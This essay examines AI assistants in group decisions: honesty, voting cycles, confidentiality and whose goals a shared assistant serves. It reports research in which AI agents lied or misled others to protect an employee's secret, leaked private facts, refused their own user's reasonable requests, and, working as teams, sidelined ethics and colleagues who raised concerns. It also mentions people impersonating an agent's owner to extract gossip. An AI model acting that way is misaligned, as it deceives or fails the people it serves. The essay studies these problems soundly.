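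A label can also make people doubt good information. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers doubted such headlines even when they were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. Instead of "AI-generated", a group would be better served by a label that specifies what the AI did and who checked it, such as "The AI found this older scan and the radiologist checked it".

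Marchal and colleagues want a system to be able to show which evidence it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting sources and what would make its conclusion fail. The last is particularly useful in a meeting. If the AI writes in its note that its advice assumes no exposure to asbestos, the chest physician has an obvious reason to speak.

Developers already test whether a model's citations support its claims. But a model can cite a sound source for an answer it reached in some other way, and the reasoning it writes out may be plausible without reflecting how it produced the answer. Researchers are developing ways to trace the computation inside a model, but Marchal and colleagues caution that these may not work on the largest models.

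### Where the requirements conflict

When a group asks an AI to play devil's advocate, the AI may have to argue for something that its own evidence suggests is false. It can stay honest if it announces the role, makes only claims it can support and gives its real estimate separately. But feigned objections tend to be less convincing than sincere ones, so announcing the role may make the objections less effective. One compromise is for the AI to give its real estimate only after the group has answered the objections.

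Even true objections can mislead, because an advocate picks them to support one side. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, about half as many people found the rule when shown examples chosen to contradict their guesses as when shown examples chosen without regard to those guesses. A discussion is more complicated than a number game, but the result suggests asking the AI for the most informative facts, whichever side they support, before asking it for objections. A critic should also be brief, because an AI that can produce 37 claims in a conversation might win an argument it ought to lose. Chiang and colleagues' interactive critics kept each challenge to one or two sentences.

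Strict neutrality conflicts with honesty too. An assistant that isn't allowed to criticise a user's position could let a false statistic pass, which the user would then repeat at the meeting. Developers could allow the assistant to correct facts but not to judge values. This would work for a wrong crime rate, but less well when people disagree about which facts matter.

Disclosing that a participant is an AI can weaken its influence even when that influence is beneficial. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which 554 people discussed Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, but it fell further when they thought they were talking to a person. This could give developers a reason to hide the AI, but in a group, doing so would also hide how many of the opinions came from one source. Members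 who found out later would have good reason to distrust the AI's next contribution, even if it was accurate.

Full explanations of an AI system's reasoning take time to read and, as Marchal and colleagues point out, can encourage misplaced trust. In most meetings, it would be better for the system to give a short answer with its main source and its weakest assumption, and provide the rest on request.

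The hardest conflict may be between supporting people's reasoning and giving them what they ask for. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that users may find an assistant pedantic if it keeps offering other perspectives. A doctor with four minutes for each patient may reasonably want an answer rather than a question about her reasoning. The lung panel could have the assistant answer directly when its confidence is high and the doctors' recorded votes agree with its answer, and ask questions first in all other cases. The doctors would then spend their time on the cases where discussion is most likely to change the decision, though they would still need to check some of the easy ones to find out whether the assistant's confidence was justified.

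## Whose goals a group's AI system should serve

Unlike the doctors on the lung panel, who all want the right diagnosis, members of other groups often want different things. In those cases, making an AI system honest and well calibrated doesn't settle whose wishes it should serve.

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom have to choose a new colleague from three candidates.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
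|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Sam | B | C | A |
| Tom | C | A | B |

An AI is helping three people choose between candidates A, B and C, and it knows exactly what each person wants. Ruth and Tom prefer A to B, Ruth and Sam prefer B to C, and Sam and Tom prefer C to A. Whichever candidate the AI recommends, two of the three would prefer the same alternative. An instruction to do what the group wants is therefore undefined, and learning more about the members wouldn't help.

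The AI could compare two candidates and then compare the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins but then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, A gets the job, and if it starts with A and C, B does. Whoever sets the order therefore determines who is hired, even though a majority supports every step.

### No neutral way to count

Larger groups have the same problem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. Majorities again prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and three well-known voting methods pick three different winners.

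| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second place | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant run-off | Remove the option with the fewest first places, then compare the other two | A, by 12 votes to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest of the three majorities | B |

No method of combining people's rankings can avoid the difficulty altogether. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet three reasonable conditions: the method must produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, put A above B if everyone does, and rank A and B based only on how people rank those two. Designers usually give up the last condition, but they can do so in many ways, and someone has to choose one.

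### A private assistant for each member

Suppose a former colleague has told Ruth in confidence that C harassed her. Without C, Ruth's favourite, A, would beat B by two votes to one, so what Ruth knows could decide the appointment. But because Ruth would get the result she wants, Sam and Tom have a reason to distrust an objection that she won't explain.

If each member has a private assistant, Ruth's will argue against C, and the others will ask why. Her assistant can then reveal the secret, give a misleading reason, refuse to give one or drop the objection. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) recreated this dilemma in a simulated workplace, where AI agents acted for four employees who had to share out two tasks. One task meant working with a man called Bob, and private messages showed that both employees who could take it were avoiding him because of harassment. Another agent chaired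 the discussion and kept asking for reasons.

Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Although nobody had told them to deceive anyone, 41 of these agents made false claims and another 66 misled the others in subtler ways, such as presenting a true but minor consideration as their real reason. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

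Under stricter confidentiality instructions, agents kept the secret more often but also deceived people more often. With no such instruction, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. This fell to 29% with a moderate instruction and 1% with a strict one, but the share of agents that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% to about 20%. In another test, telling agents never to lie for their employee did not reduce false claims.

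The researchers had removed the agents' easy alternatives, for example by telling them not to pass the decision to someone else. The results come from one scenario and show what agents do without those alternatives, not how often they would deceive a real hiring panel.

A loyal assistant can also be too guarded. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that each acted for one party while another pressed them for information or concessions. Nine models failed the person they served in at most about 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing that person's own reasonable requests. Ruth's assistant might protect her secret by refusing to summarise her own notes on C. Better instructions and extra training reduced leaks or refusals at the expense of the other, and nothing the researchers tried eliminated both. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells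 agents of this kind.)

Keeping a secret is harder for an AI system when several people are in the conversation. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) gave models private facts about one employee and had them answer a colleague's question, either one-on-one or in front of the whole team. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked private information in 9.9% of one-on-one replies and 23.5% of group replies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 14.2% and 26.7%. In both settings, the researchers had told the models who should not receive the information. The conversations were synthetic, and another model judged what counted as a leak.

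Even if all three assistants kept every secret and never lied, they could leave the panel worse informed. Each would have a reason not to mention the weaknesses of its own member's favourite, so the assistants would help create a hidden profile.

### One assistant for the whole group

A shared assistant would have no reason to protect any one member's favourite, but Ruth would have less reason to confide in it. If she told it the allegation about C, it could betray her confidence by telling Sam and Tom, or it could advise against C without saying why, in which case the panel would have to trust evidence that nobody could check. If Ruth foresees this, she will not tell the assistant about the allegation.

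Other members may also try to get secrets out of the assistant. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes a researcher's personal AI agent that joined group chats with friends. People in several groups tried to get gossip out of it, and one impersonated its owner to persuade it to act. An assistant that everyone confides in would have more secrets to protect than that agent, which served one person.

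It is also unclear what serving a group means when the group judges badly. *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 748 people, in groups of four, elected leaders whose scores on a survival task determined their groups' rewards. When names and genders were visible, groups elected men 64% of the time, although the groups were gender-balanced and men did no better at the task. The researchers put the average gap between the elected leader and the best available one at 15%.

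Language models then read the groups' discussions and simulated the same people in the election. Google's model tended to elect the leaders that the people had elected, with a similar loss of quality. Anthropic's model agreed with the people less often but chose better leaders, with a gap of only 2%. A hiring panel should prefer the first model if it wants an AI to carry out its own judgment, and the second if it wants the best colleague. In either case, the panel could say that the AI is doing what the group wants. The models were small, dated from 2025 and played voters rather than assistants, so the experiment illustrates this choice better than it predicts how today's systems would behave.

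### An assistant that serves a procedure

The panel could instead agree on rules before seeing the candidates and have the assistant apply them to everyone. The rules might require each member to record a private ranking before the discussion and to send confidential allegations to a personnel officer outside the panel. They might also name a voting method to use in case of a cycle. The assistant would tell Ruth to take the allegation to the officer, and it would not repeat the allegation or let it affect the advice it gives the others.

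This design doesn't need a group preference, and members can check whether the assistant followed the rules. But if the officer can't confirm the allegation in time, the panel may hire C. Any procedure that is fair to both C and the former colleague carries some risk of this.

The panel must also choose rules that are hard to exploit. In one of Conitzer's examples, two people rate an option 6 out of 10 and a third privately thinks it deserves a 3. If all three are honest, the average is 5. If the third person reports 0, the average falls to 4, closer to her real rating of 3. The median is 6 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

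The way options are listed can also change a group's decision. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors and the option with the most first choices wins, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. An AI assistant could change a hiring panel's decision in the same way by listing one candidate twice, as a full-time and a part-time appointment.

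This design suits a hiring panel best of the three, mainly because the other panel members can see when it goes wrong. Ruth could still use a private assistant to prepare, as long as it doesn't speak for her in the meeting.

### The people who run the system

Ruth, Sam and Tom's employer probably pays for their assistant, and the employer may want a cheap appointment. The platform that hosts the conversation may keep a record of it. In the group chats, the AI looked to friends like another participant, but its builder's server logged the conversation. The developer earns more if people keep coming back, and they are more likely to come back to an AI that flatters them.

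*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, the legal duty that requires a guardian to act in a child's best interests. This duty would forbid a provider from selling or using what Ruth confides in ways that harm her. But it would not settle what a shared assistant owes Ruth when her interests conflict with Tom's.

An employer, like a hospital that wants fewer biopsies, can tilt the decision through the assistant's defaults, such as which candidates it compares first and which voting method it applies. In the cycle above, a default that compares A with B first gives C the job. Many busy panels will never look at these settings. The employer should still be able to give instructions, since some will be legitimate, such as a ban on asking candidates whether they plan to have children. But the panel should be able to read the instructions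 and defaults, see who wrote them and change those that are the panel's to decide.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that whether restrictions of this kind are coercive depends on the alternatives. A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. If it does coerce people, whoever set its rules is responsible. By this test, restrictions are more likely to be coercive in workplaces than in consumer products, because an employee whose company requires one assistant for all hiring can't switch to another. That strengthens the case for giving staff a say in how the assistant works.

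### Public input into a model's rules

Developers settle many of an assistant's rules before any group uses it. In one common method, people choose between a model's answers, and training then favours the kind of answer they chose. In another, called constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of written principles. Conitzer and colleagues ask who gets to make these choices and how developers combine them when people disagree. They propose having several people rank the same answers, then combining the rankings with a stated voting rule before training. Without this step, training still combines people's preferences, and some standard versions do so through what amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that near-identical options can easily distort.

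In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for an AI model online and voted on one another's. The organisers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge AI answers, compared their judgments with its written rules for models, and revised some of the rules.

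Conitzer and colleagues expect wider input to make systems fairer, reduce blind spots and win more acceptance. Steingrüber and Baum are less convinced. Supporters of public input sometimes cite Condorcet's theorem to argue that large crowds judge better, but the theorem assumes that there is a right answer. People usually consult the public on moral questions because nobody can be sure there is one. A panel of experts could also vote and claim the same benefit.

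Steingrüber and Baum also ask what justifies the procedure itself. Equal votes and open discussion are moral choices that some people could reasonably reject, and a vote on how to vote would itself need justifying. A third objection is that people who disagree deeply may agree on very little. Choosing principles with broad support, as in the American exercise, leaves out the ones that divide people, which are often the ones a model most needs guidance on.

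Neither experts alone nor the public alone may be enough to decide whose goals a group's AI system should serve. One proposal is to combine the two while preventing any single AI from becoming dominant. If people can choose between differently aligned systems, fewer of them have to live with rules they reject. But Conitzer and colleagues note that having several systems could also divide people, and that the systems could come into conflict with one another.

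A panel of three can avoid some of these problems because its members can all agree on a procedure before they know whom it will favour, which a whole country can't do.

### When aligned agents don't add up

Even if each private assistant served its member perfectly, the hiring panel would still have a cycle, so agents aligned with individuals need not produce a result that suits the group. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which AI agents plan aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a delivery company. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down.

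A stronger claim is that agents trained to behave well act worse in a group than alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* by comparing a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its models. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for problems based on cases in which US regulators had acted against companies. In two others, they wrote software, including a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

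With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents achieved more of the business goals than single agents but scored lower on ethics, which measured how closely their work followed Anthropic's published principles. On the business proposals, single agents' ethics scores were 2.9 points higher on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing the task, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.3 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

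The transcripts suggest two causes. First, agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethics because nobody had made it part of their task. Second, colleagues ignored agents that raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. Reviewers didn't reliably help. One approved a colleague's plan to recommend misinformation, even though its own program was more balanced. If a hospital assigned scans, the budget and appointments to separate agents, they could neglect the patient's welfare in the same way.

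The finding doesn't hold for every model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared on the business proposals and the sepsis task, but stayed the same on the news recommendation task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, though one scored low on ethics even when working alone and another struggled to work in a team at all.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites this experiment and De Marzo's simulations of conformity as evidence that alignment "does not compose", but acknowledges that no such study showed that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. An agent that ignores a colleague's warning about harm could itself be called misaligned. On that view, tests on single agents missed a fault the agents already had. Either way, developers need to test the whole team.

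### Whether alignment is the main obstacle

Großmann also argues that even well-aligned systems can do harm because of how institutions use them. One example is a program that predicts where crime will happen. If police send more officers to an area, they record more crime there, so the program recommends sending still more. This can happen even if every record is accurate and the program deceives no one. Many failures in groups are of this kind, including misplaced reliance on honest advice.

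| Failure | Would a better-aligned AI repair it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant flatters a member or slants the facts | Yes | Tests by outsiders, since users may enjoy the flattery |
| An assistant leaks a secret or lies to protect it | Partly | A separate channel for confidential matters |
| People accept wrong advice and reject right advice | Partly, if its confidence becomes more informative | Feedback on results, or dividing the work in advance |
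| Everyone copies the same honest mistake | No | Recording votes before anyone sees the advice |
| People who get good private answers stop sharing knowledge | No | Rewards for contributing |
| Preferences form a cycle | No | A voting rule chosen in advance |
| The employer sets defaults that favour itself | Not if the AI is loyal to the employer | Defaults that the group can read and change |

For AI systems that only give advice, the objection is largely right. In most experiments on advice, nobody had built the AI to mislead people, and much of the lost accuracy came from how people used it. A hospital can also change when people see the advice, or who decides which cases, without waiting for a better model.

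The objection is weaker for agents that negotiate on people's behalf and know their secrets. If Ruth's assistant invents a reason to reject C, votes based on that lie will count even under a fair voting rule. Großmann doesn't dispute this, and still regards alignment as an important way to control risk.

Better procedures can also make it easier for an AI to be honest. The agents in the simulated workplace had to explain themselves in front of the group and had nobody to refer the matter to. If the hiring panel has a personnel officer for confidential concerns, Ruth's assistant can refer her objection there instead of inventing an explanation for Sam and Tom.
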